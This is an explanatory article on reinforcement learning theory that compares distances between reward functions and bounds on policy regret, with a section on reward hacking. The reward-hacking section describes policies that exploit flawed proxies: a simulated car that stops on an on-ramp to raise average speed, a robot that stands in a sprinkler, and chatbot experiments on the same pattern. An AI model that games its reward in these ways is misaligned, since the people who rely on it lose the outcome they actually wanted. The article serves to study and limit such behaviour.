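# Which distances between reward functions predict policy regret

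## Rewards, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total. The rule that sets the numbers is the reward function. For a board game, the rule is easy to write, with 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Most tasks have no such rule, so designers use a substitute, such as a formula that roughly tracks what they want or a model trained to predict human judgments. This substitute is called the *proxy reward*, while the reward function that defines what the designers want is called the *true reward*.

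A system that optimizes the proxy will often lose some true reward. How much it loses depends on how the two functions differ, but that difference is hard to define. Two reward functions can have very different values and still lead to the same behavior. They can also match almost everywhere except where the optimized system ends up. Researchers have proposed several distances that summarize the difference between reward functions as a single number. The main question about each is whether a small distance means a small loss of true reward.

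### Return and occupancy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities τ(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t in the total, so later rewards count for less.

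A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, which earns

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The return J(π) is the average of this sum over the trajectories the policy π might produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. The *ordering of policies* is the ranking of all policies by their return.

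There is a second way to write J, and much of the theory of reward distances leans on it. For every transition (s, a, s′), add up the probability that the policy makes that transition at step 0, at step 1, at step 2 and so on, discounting as before:

η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γ^t · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s′)

These numbers, one per transition, form the policy's occupancy measure. Now write the reward function as a list of the same length. Each time the policy makes a given transition it earns the same reward, apart from the discount, so the terms of J can be grouped by transition instead of by time step. What multiplies R(s, a, s′) after the regrouping is exactly η(s, a, s′), and therefore

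J(π) = η · R,

the dot product of the two lists. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this splits the return into a step that has nothing to do with the reward and a step that is linear in it.

If a proxy is off by δ on a single transition, its estimate of a policy's return is therefore off by δ times the policy's occupancy of that transition. The error has no effect if no policy ever makes the transition, but it can cause large regret if the optimized policy makes it often.

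### Regret

Regret is the true return lost by using the proxy. It equals the true return of a policy that is optimal for the true reward, minus the true return of the policy chosen with the proxy. Regret scales with the units of the reward, so the raw number means little on its own. Normalized regret divides it by the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns, so 0 means no loss and 1 means the proxy led to the worst available policy.

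Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue for this divisor over the obvious alternative, the overall size of the reward function. Suppose a policy loses a tiny amount ε, and the whole range from worst to best is barely wider than ε. Nearly everything that was at stake is gone, however large the individual rewards may be. (If all policies earn the same, the divisor is zero, but then there was nothing to lose.)

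### Why subtracting rewards misleads

The simplest distance is the L2 distance, the length of the difference between two reward functions. Two pairs of rewards used by Skalse and Abate show that this distance can be small when regret is high and large when regret is low.

Let R be any reward under which some policies have higher returns than others. The distance between R and 100R is 99 times the length of R, yet both rank policies identically because every return is multiplied by 100. For a very small positive ε, the distance between εR and −εR is only 2ε times the length of R, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

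The proxy closer to the true reward in L2 distance can have higher regret. Suppose R has length 1, the true reward is 0.001R, and a designer must choose between the proxies 0.1R and −0.001R. Their L2 distances from the true reward are 0.099 and 0.002. If the designer chooses the closer proxy, −0.001R, the normalized regret is 1, whereas 0.1R would have given 0.

### Changes that keep the ordering of policies

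A better distance has to ignore the changes to a reward that make no difference to the ordering. There are three of them.

**Positive scaling** multiplies the reward by a positive constant. It multiplies every return by the same constant, and the ordering stays put.

**Potential shaping** is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. The system now earns a bonus for moving to states of higher potential and pays for moving back. This looks like a serious change in incentives. Along a trajectory, though, the added terms are

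[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, and the start state does not depend on the policy. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the start state, so the differences in return between policies stay the same, and so does regret.

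Tasks that end after finitely many steps need one more condition, because γ^TΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero before the task ends. If terminal states had different potentials, a policy could gain extra reward by ending in one with a higher potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the standard remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

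The cancellation needs both halves of the term. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away from it, and the cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the case to a toy problem without discounting, in which each step earns −1 and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the cyclist can repeat them forever. With a potential that rises by 3 per step toward the goal, the step back loses an extra 3, so the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

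*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduces **next-state redistribution**, which changes the rewards for different next states while preserving the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with probability one half each, and earns 1 either way. Changing the rewards to 5 for x and −3 for y keeps the average at 1. A policy can choose the action but not which state follows, so its expected return stays the same. Rewards on impossible transitions can take any value because they don't affect the average.

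Skalse and Abate state the theorem that ties these together: two rewards give the same ordering of policies in an environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. They had proved it earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for environments with finitely many states and actions. The "only if" half matters most for building distances, because it says that the list is complete. (Adding a constant to all rewards might look like a fourth item, but it is potential shaping with the same potential everywhere.)

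Scaling and shaping preserve the ordering in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever the transition probabilities and the start distribution. Whether redistribution preserves it depends on the transition probabilities. If the action above led to x nine times in ten, the altered rewards would average 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.2, while the original ones would still average 1. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping and proved that, conversely, apart from positive scaling, any change other than shaping may produce suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

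Distances can therefore differ in how many of these invariances they include. EPIC, a distance meant to hold in any environment, is unaffected by scaling and shaping. STARC, a family of distances for a known environment, is also unaffected by redistribution.

Two rewards that order policies the same way can still train differently, because the ordering doesn't determine which policy a training run will find. Designers add shaping terms because they can speed up learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which shifting the potential by a constant, which in theory should make no difference, measurably improved how well shaping worked with neural networks.

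### What kind of distance this calls for

For R and 100R to count as the same, the distance between them must be zero even though they are different functions. A pseudometric allows this, unlike an ordinary metric, but still has the other properties of a metric: the distance from anything to itself is zero, distances are never negative, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

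*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a practical use for the last property, the triangle inequality. When querying the true reward takes a lot of effort, for example because each value requires a human judgment, researchers can query it a limited number of times and fit a stand-in that lies within a small distance ε of it. They can then compare any number of learned rewards with the stand-in, because each learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in.

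### The rollout method

One can evaluate a proxy reward without computing a distance, by training a policy on the proxy, letting it act, and adding up the true reward it earns. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and researchers had usually evaluated learned rewards this way. Its strength is that it measures the loss directly.

Evaluating a reward by training a policy on it also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate reward needs its own training run. A policy may do badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed to optimize a good reward, and this method doesn't distinguish the two. In the second case, it gives a false negative for a good reward.

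False positives are more worrying. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the trained system goes there and the test detects no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Their gridworld example shows the same problem with two rewards, "Path" and "Cliff", which share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. When moves can slip sideways, the optimal policy for Cliff detours along the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into the cliff, which has a penalty of 4.

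Something similar happened with rewards learned from data. In a task where a point must move around a wall to a goal, a reward and a policy were trained together. Policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.19. The policies trained alongside two of the learned rewards did about as well, at −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards got −27.3 and −30.7, so judging the rewards by their original policies would have made both look good when they were not.

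How much the A, B, C case matters depends on how the reward will be used. As long as A is reachable, regret is zero, and the rollout method gives the right answer for that environment. That answer is a false positive only for people who plan to use the reward elsewhere or train on it again under other conditions, as many do. But a distance designed to cover every possible environment may also penalize disagreements that never come up in the environment of interest.

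### A three-option example

A very small example is enough to compare the measures. A system chooses one of three options, a, b or c, and then the task ends. The data for checking the proxy contain the three options in very unequal proportions.

| Option | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |

The proxy is exactly right about a and b, which make up 99% of the data, and wrong about c.

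A policy here consists of three probabilities, which are also its occupancy measure. A policy that chose options as often as they occur in the data would have a true return of 0.50 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.745. Although the proxy is right 99% of the time, the policy that is optimal for it always picks c and has a true return of 0. The best achievable true return is 1 and the worst is 0, so the regret and the normalized regret are both 1, the maximum.

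Of the harmless changes, shaping only adds the same number, −Φ(start), to every option, because the potential is zero once the task has ended. Redistribution changes nothing, because each option has a single outcome. Two rewards therefore order the policies identically exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This is stricter than ranking the three options alike, because policies can randomize. Under the true reward, b is worth exactly as much as a coin flip between a and c. Raising b to 0.9 keeps the options in the same order but makes b better than the coin flip. The proxy fails even the looser test of ranking the options alike, because it puts c first, and multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant can't change that.

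## Bounding regret by the largest reward error

In the three-option example, a single wrong entry does all the damage: the proxy gives c a reward of 2 where the true reward is 0. The most cautious way to compare two reward functions is to find the worst entry of this kind and ignore the rest. Write R for the true reward and R̂ for the proxy. Their largest error, which mathematicians call the L∞ distance, is

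ε = max |R(s, a, s′) − R̂(s, a, s′)|,

where the maximum runs over all transitions.

If ε is small, the raw regret is small too, for any transition probabilities and any start distribution. This guarantee doesn't depend on the data used to build the proxy or on which states the trained policy visits. Unlike a good result from the rollout method, it still holds if the environment changes later.

### The derivation

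If the two rewards never differ by more than ε on a step, then a policy's return under one differs from its return under the other by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Let J be the return under the true reward and Ĵ the return under the proxy. Let π₁ be the best policy for the true reward and π₂ the best policy for the proxy. Then:

1. J(π₁) ≤ Ĵ(π₁) + ε/(1 − γ), because the two returns of π₁ are that close.
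2. Ĵ(π₁) ≤ Ĵ(π₂), because π₂ has the highest proxy return.
3. Ĵ(π₂) ≤ J(π₂) + ε/(1 − γ), because the two returns of π₂ are that close as well.

Chaining the lines gives J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). The left side is the regret.

Only the second line uses optimality, and it requires only that π₂ have at least as high a proxy return as π₁. Skalse and Abate prove the bound for any two policies that meet this condition, so it also covers training runs that stop early. If a run starts from π₁ and ends at a policy with a higher proxy return, the true return has fallen by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

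The bound has a factor of 2 because the proxy may both underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the policy chosen by optimizing the proxy. If the proxy never exceeds the true reward, it can't overestimate a policy's value, so the bound is half as large. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) presents an algorithm designed to exploit this. It subtracts a penalty from the learned reward where data are scarce, so that with high probability the learned reward doesn't exceed the true one.

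### A case that reaches the bound

No smaller bound that uses only ε and γ can be correct, as an example with one state and two actions shows. The actions, x and y, both lead back to the same state. The true reward is 0.1 for x and 0 for y, and the proxy reward is 0.05 for both, so the largest error is 0.05. Because the proxy rewards are equal, always choosing y is optimal under the proxy, but that policy loses 0.1 on every step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted losses add up to 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the formula also gives 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10. The result doesn't depend on the tie. If the proxy reward for y is slightly higher, y is the only optimal choice under the proxy, and the regret is still close to the bound.

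When γ is 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Discounting shrinks later errors so slowly that an error repeated at every step forever has the same total effect as 100 undiscounted errors of the same size.

How serious this is depends on how the true reward is spread over time. If a task can give a reward of up to 1 on every step, returns can reach 100, and a largest error of 0.01 allows a loss of 2 out of that 100. The same error matters much more in a task that gives a reward only once. Suppose a system can step to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterward, or stay where it is and get nothing. A proxy gives 0.005 for each step of staying, 0.995 for stepping to the goal, and −0.005 for each step after that, so its largest error is 0.005. Staying forever has a proxy return of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, and going straight to the goal has 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5. Because these returns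 are equal, a policy that is optimal for the proxy may stay forever and lose the entire true return of 1, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.005 × 100.

### Where the largest error misleads

A sample can miss the largest error. In the three-option example, c makes up 1% of the data, so 100 random draws miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the largest error found is then 0. More draws would turn up c, but in general a long run of draws without an error is evidence only that errors are rare in the data, not that the rare ones are small. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It equals the true reward of their maze task everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random exploration seldom reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does. Policies trained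 on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

Bounding the largest reward error from data requires a further assumption, for example that similar transitions have similar rewards, or that someone can check every transition. Knowing the range of the rewards is not enough. If both reward functions lie between −1 and 1, the largest error is at most 2 and the bound on regret is 4/(1 − γ), but the returns of any two policies already differ by at most 2/(1 − γ).

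The maximum also gives full weight to transitions that hardly matter. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, show a toy environment in which no policy can reach one of the states, and even the best policy reaches another with a probability of only one in a million. Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, without discounting, and the proxy is off by 1 in the one-in-a-million state and correct elsewhere. The error changes the expected return of any policy by at most 0.00001, but the bound, with 10 steps in place of 1/(1 − γ), is 20.

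Finally, rescaling or shaping the proxy changes its largest error but not its regret. A proxy equal to twice the true reward has no regret, but its largest error is as big as the largest true reward. Giving a single state a potential of 10 adds 9.9 to the reward for entering that state and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.99, a perfect proxy shaped this way has a regret bound of 2,000, although its regret is still zero.

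A small reward scale also causes a problem, because the bound limits *raw* regret. For the earlier pair 0.001R and −0.001R, raw regret is tiny because every return is tiny, but normalized regret is 1. Dividing the bound by the range of achievable true returns gives a bound on normalized regret, but computing that range requires knowledge of the environment.

### Choosing the best equivalent version of the proxy

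The sensitivity to scaling and shaping has a remedy. All equivalent versions of a proxy have the same regret, so one may apply the bound to the version with the smallest largest error:

ε′ = inf over λ > 0 and Φ of max |R(s, a, s′) − λR̂(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)|

Here λ is the scale, Φ is the potential, and "inf" means the smallest value reached or approached. With finitely many states and actions, the minimization is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The repaired bound, 2ε′/(1 − γ), still holds for any transition probabilities.

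Only the proxy may be rescaled freely. If we could also shrink the true reward, we could scale both functions toward zero, and the distance would be zero for every pair. Gleave and colleagues apply the same idea to an average error in their NPEC baseline, and they normalize the result to avoid this problem.

When an environment's transition probabilities are known, one can also minimize over next-state redistribution. This removes errors on impossible transitions, but not errors in the expected reward of an action in a state that policies almost never reach. The resulting bound holds only for that environment.

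The three-option task lasts a single step, so the bound is 2ε and shaping can only add a constant. The table lists several equivalent versions of the proxy. Its last row gives the constant they approach as the scale goes to zero.

| Version of the proxy | a | b | c | Largest error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
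| Minus 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Times 0.1, plus 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Limit as the scale goes to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The raw bound of 4 is four times the range of the true reward. Subtracting 1 is the best constant shift, because it splits the error of 2 evenly between c and the other two options. If rescaling is also allowed, the smallest achievable error at scale λ (for λ up to 1) is (1 + λ)/2, so shrinking the proxy lowers the bound. As λ approaches 0, the bound falls toward 1, which happens to be the actual regret.

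That agreement is less informative than it looks. The proxy has shrunk to nothing by the last row, and shrinking any other proxy the same way would also give a bound of 1. Because the task's true rewards run from 0 to 1, that bound doesn't rule out any possible regret.

Suppose the proxy reward for c were 0.999 instead of 2. The proxy's optimal policy would choose a, with no regret. The best equivalent version of the proxy would still have an error of 0.4995, so the bound on regret would be 0.999. Such a large bound makes sense if training is imperfect. A policy that always picks c falls only 0.001 short of the best proxy return but gets none of the true reward. A policy that picks a 99.8% of the time and b otherwise has the same proxy return and a true return of 0.999, so the gap in true return between the two policies equals the bound.

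### Uniform guarantees in learning theory

Theorists accept such a pessimistic bound when they want one guarantee to cover every reward or every policy. They usually avoid the problem of scale by fixing a range for the rewards, such as 0 to 1.

In reward-free exploration, a system first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a good policy using only the data it has collected. Jin and colleagues prove that a single dataset can suffice for every reward function, even those an adversary picks after seeing the data. Here the reward is exact and the errors are in the estimated transition probabilities, but the three-line argument still applies. If the estimates put every policy's return within some margin of the truth, the policy planned from them has regret of at most twice that margin. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an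 algorithm designed to shrink this margin for all policies and reward functions at once.

Exploring well enough to handle every possible reward takes a lot of data. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε now the regret we accept. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that exploration for arbitrary rewards needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes when transition probabilities can change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 already achieved that rate up to logarithmic factors, so the proof settles a conjecture. If the reward will come from a limited class fixed in advance, the order drops to H³SA/ε² for small ε. In an environment with a thousand states, preparing for every possible reward therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much data as preparing for such a class,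 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's behavior, uses the largest reward error itself. Many rewards explain the same behavior, so theorists often estimate the whole set of rewards for which the expert is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count an estimated set as accurate to within ε if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other with a largest error of at most ε. They justify this choice by its link to regret: accuracy ε in this sense limits the loss from optimizing a recovered reward to a multiple of Hε. They also show that the necessary number of samples is of order

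(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. A very plain method matches this up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of state, action and step equally often until the remaining uncertainty is below ε.

The result needs a broad class of rewards and can fail if, for example, rewards may depend only on the state. Suppose an expert picks the action that is slightly more likely to lead to state x than to state y. This choice implies that x is at least as good as y. If a tiny estimation error makes the action look slightly less likely to lead to x than to y, the same choice implies that y is at least as good as x. If the true reward is 1 for x and −1 for y, the closest reward consistent with the mistaken estimate is 0 for both, which is an error of 1 however small the estimation error was.

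*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. The method takes several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of optimal, and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. The paper bounds the regret of a truly optimal demonstrator under any remaining reward. As that bound goes to zero, every remaining reward comes arbitrarily close, measured by largest error, to one for which this demonstrator is optimal. The remaining set can still include a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and is useless for training, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards.

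Metelli and colleagues can control the largest error because they assume a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. They note that a learner that has to reach states by acting cannot control this error when some states are almost unreachable. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are SH pairs of state and step, and a policy that reaches an ignored pair loses at most H in reward, so the total expected loss from ignoring them is at most ε/2. For inverse reinforcement learning, Metelli and colleagues suggest replacing the largest error on any transition with the largest average error that any policy would encounter along its own path.

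## Weighting errors by where the policy goes

The largest reward error counts in full even if it falls on a transition that no policy ever makes. The occupancy measure offers a less wasteful weighting. A policy's true return is η · R and its proxy return is η · R̂, so

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = η · (R̂ − R).

This is an identity, not a bound, and errors of opposite sign can cancel.

### Where regret comes from

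As before, let π₁ be the best policy for the true reward and π₂ the best policy for the proxy. Adding and subtracting their proxy returns splits the regret into three terms.

| Term | Formula | Three-option example |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the comparison policy | J(π₁) − Ĵ(π₁) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Proxy advantage of the comparison policy | Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₂) | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Error on the optimized policy | Ĵ(π₂) − J(π₂) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
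| Regret (the sum) | J(π₁) − J(π₂) | 1 |

The proxy advantage is never positive, so any regret must come from the proxy undervaluing π₁ or overvaluing π₂.

Overvaluing π₂ is usually the bigger problem, because optimization selects for high proxy rewards, including overestimates. Suppose the proxy correctly values one option at 0.5. Another 100 options are worth 0, and the proxy's error on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. These errors average about zero, but the option with the highest proxy reward is almost certainly one that the proxy overestimates by 1, so the regret is 0.5. π₁ depends only on the true reward, so there is no similar selection for errors that undervalue it.

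### From the data to the optimized policy

Using the identity in advance is circular. The data for checking a proxy come from existing behavior, but optimization then shifts the policy, and with it the occupancy measure, toward high proxy rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed stops its car on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.

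A change of measure relates errors on the data to errors under the new policy. Let ρ(x) be the share of transition x in the data, and let d(x) = (1 − γ)η(x), which rescales the occupancy measure so that it adds up to 1. Let K be the largest value of d(x)/ρ(x). Then

(1 − γ)·|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Σ d(x)·|R̂(x) − R(x)|
= Σ [d(x)/ρ(x)]·ρ(x)·|R̂(x) − R(x)|
≤ K · Σ ρ(x)·|R̂(x) − R(x)|.

The last sum is the average absolute error on the data. In the three-option example, it is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The optimized policy always picks c, which makes up 1% of the data, so K is 1/0.01 = 100. The bound is therefore 100 × 0.02 = 2, which equals the error under the optimized policy.

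A bound on regret also needs the ratio for the comparison policy. Always picking a has a ratio of 2, so regret is at most 2 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.04. The actual regret is 1, and most of the gap comes from ignoring the negative proxy advantage. If the data contain no example of a transition that the policy makes, K is infinite and the bound is useless. (EPIC's regret guarantee uses a ratio of the same kind.)

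Many reward models learn by minimizing squared error, for which there is a version of the bound that replaces K with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ d(x)²/ρ(x) − 1.

This is the average of d(x)/ρ(x) over the policy's own transitions, minus 1. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) states the inequality behind it. For any function F with an average of zero on the data,

(average of F under the policy)² ≤ χ² · (average of F² on the data).

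To apply it here, we subtract the average error, 0.02, from each of the proxy's three errors. The average square of the resulting errors on the data is 0.0396, and χ² is 99, so the bound is √(0.0396 × 99) = 1.98. The true figure is 2 − 0.02 = 1.98, so this bound is exact too.

A rare transition can raise a maximum much more than an average. If a policy makes some transition with probability 0.001 and the data contain it with probability 0.00001, K is at least 100. If the policy otherwise matches the data, χ² is only about 0.1.

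### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use this inequality to define and limit *reward hacking*, in which a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Their definition uses a *base policy*, such as normal human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning, to exclude absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and to specify how bad the outcome must be.

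A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount where the base policy never goes. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing an r-correlated proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. If the base policy in the three-option example picks each option as often as it occurs in the data, r is about 0.73. Optimizing the proxy is then reward hacking, because it lowers the true return from 0.745 to 0.

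A learned reward meets the first condition if it fits the true reward well on the base policy's behavior. If its mean squared error there is at most ε times the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

The main theorem limits how much true return a policy can lose. Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, and multiply returns by 1 − γ. Let a policy's *gain* be its return minus the base policy's. Then

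true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where χ² compares the new policy's occupancy measure with the base policy's. The proof takes a few lines. Shift both rewards so that they average zero under the base policy, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the result has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the chi-squared inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). That average is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

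The table shows the theorem's results for the three-option example, converted back to the original units. The last row shows the policy with the highest guarantee.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 99 | −0.85 | −0.745 |
| Always a | 1 | +0.06 | +0.255 |
| a 92.1% of the time, c 7.9% | 1.32 | +0.12 | +0.176 |

Maximizing the guarantee instead of the proxy cuts regret from 1 to 0.079, although the proxy is still just as wrong about c. This means maximizing the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

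A worse proxy doesn't give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r. The guarantee can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and that fraction is 0.63 for r = 0.9 but only 0.15 for r = 0.3. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where no policy has a positive guarantee, even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards. But the base policy always has a guarantee of zero, so a policy that maximizes the guarantee is never worse than the base policy.

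### Why the penalty is on occupancy

Chatbot developers already penalize departures from a base policy, but they measure those departures by comparing action probabilities. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's. In tasks with many steps, small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in which states the policy visits.

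Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of action penalties, including KL, can guarantee against a loss of true reward. Their counterexample has a good state with low proxy reward and a bad state with high proxy reward, and the policy can't return to the good state once it leaves. The base policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the altered policy leaves with twice that probability. With γ = 0.99, this change from 1% to 2% adds almost no KL divergence but cuts the policy's discounted time in the good state by a third. When γ is close enough to 1, the action penalty is smaller than the gain in proxy reward.

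For a chatbot that gives a single reply to a prompt, the two kinds of divergence are equal, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the whole reply is one action. They can differ once a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its actions then affect its later inputs.

The choice of χ² over KL matters even for single replies. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, note that a modest KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios. Suppose a reply has probability 0.01 under the new policy and e¹⁰⁰ times less under the old one. The KL divergence can be as low as about 1, while χ² is above 10⁴¹. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a χ² term to the KL penalty for a related reason, to prevent overoptimization when training directly on preferences.

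### What happened in the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, including the traffic simulator. The second was a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political consequences of lockdowns, and the third was an insulin controller whose proxy gives the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the fourth, a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth was a chatbot task, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

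Occupancy ratios can't be computed directly in a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's transitions from the base policy's, and estimated the ratio from its output. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, at the penalty strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
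|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than its base policy, while those trained with the occupancy penalty all did better. Their gain was 86% of the gain from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the chatbot task, where both penalties act on replies, results also varied less between runs with the χ² penalty than with KL. Across five runs, another language model chose the χ² policy's replies over the base policy's 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 12% to 54% for KL.

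These results show that a good penalty strength exists, but not that a designer could find it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the researchers chose the strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do. The choice matters, because for insulin the strongest χ² occupancy penalty tested gave −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy. The theorem rules this out for a policy that maximizes the penalized objective, so presumably the training didn't reach the maximum or the estimated ratios were inaccurate. Liu and colleagues found a problem of this sort in the original method, which trained its discriminator too little and produced policies that still visited places where the base policy never goes. More training reduced those visits.

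Liu and colleagues also sharpen the theorem by calculating the worst true reward that is consistent with a given r. In the same units as before, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the policy that always picks c, this gives −0.745, exactly the actual loss. In the experiments, policies trained to maximize this guarantee had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the earlier method, and comparable true returns. The experiments still required choosing a value for r, and the value that gave the best worst-case return ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

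### Coverage when learning from preferences

The best argument for weighting by occupancy is that it measures error where it does harm. The main objection is that nobody knows the optimized policy's occupancy until training is over, and by then one could evaluate the policy directly. Theorists have faced this problem in offline preference learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, and they call the needed overlap between data and policies *coverage*.

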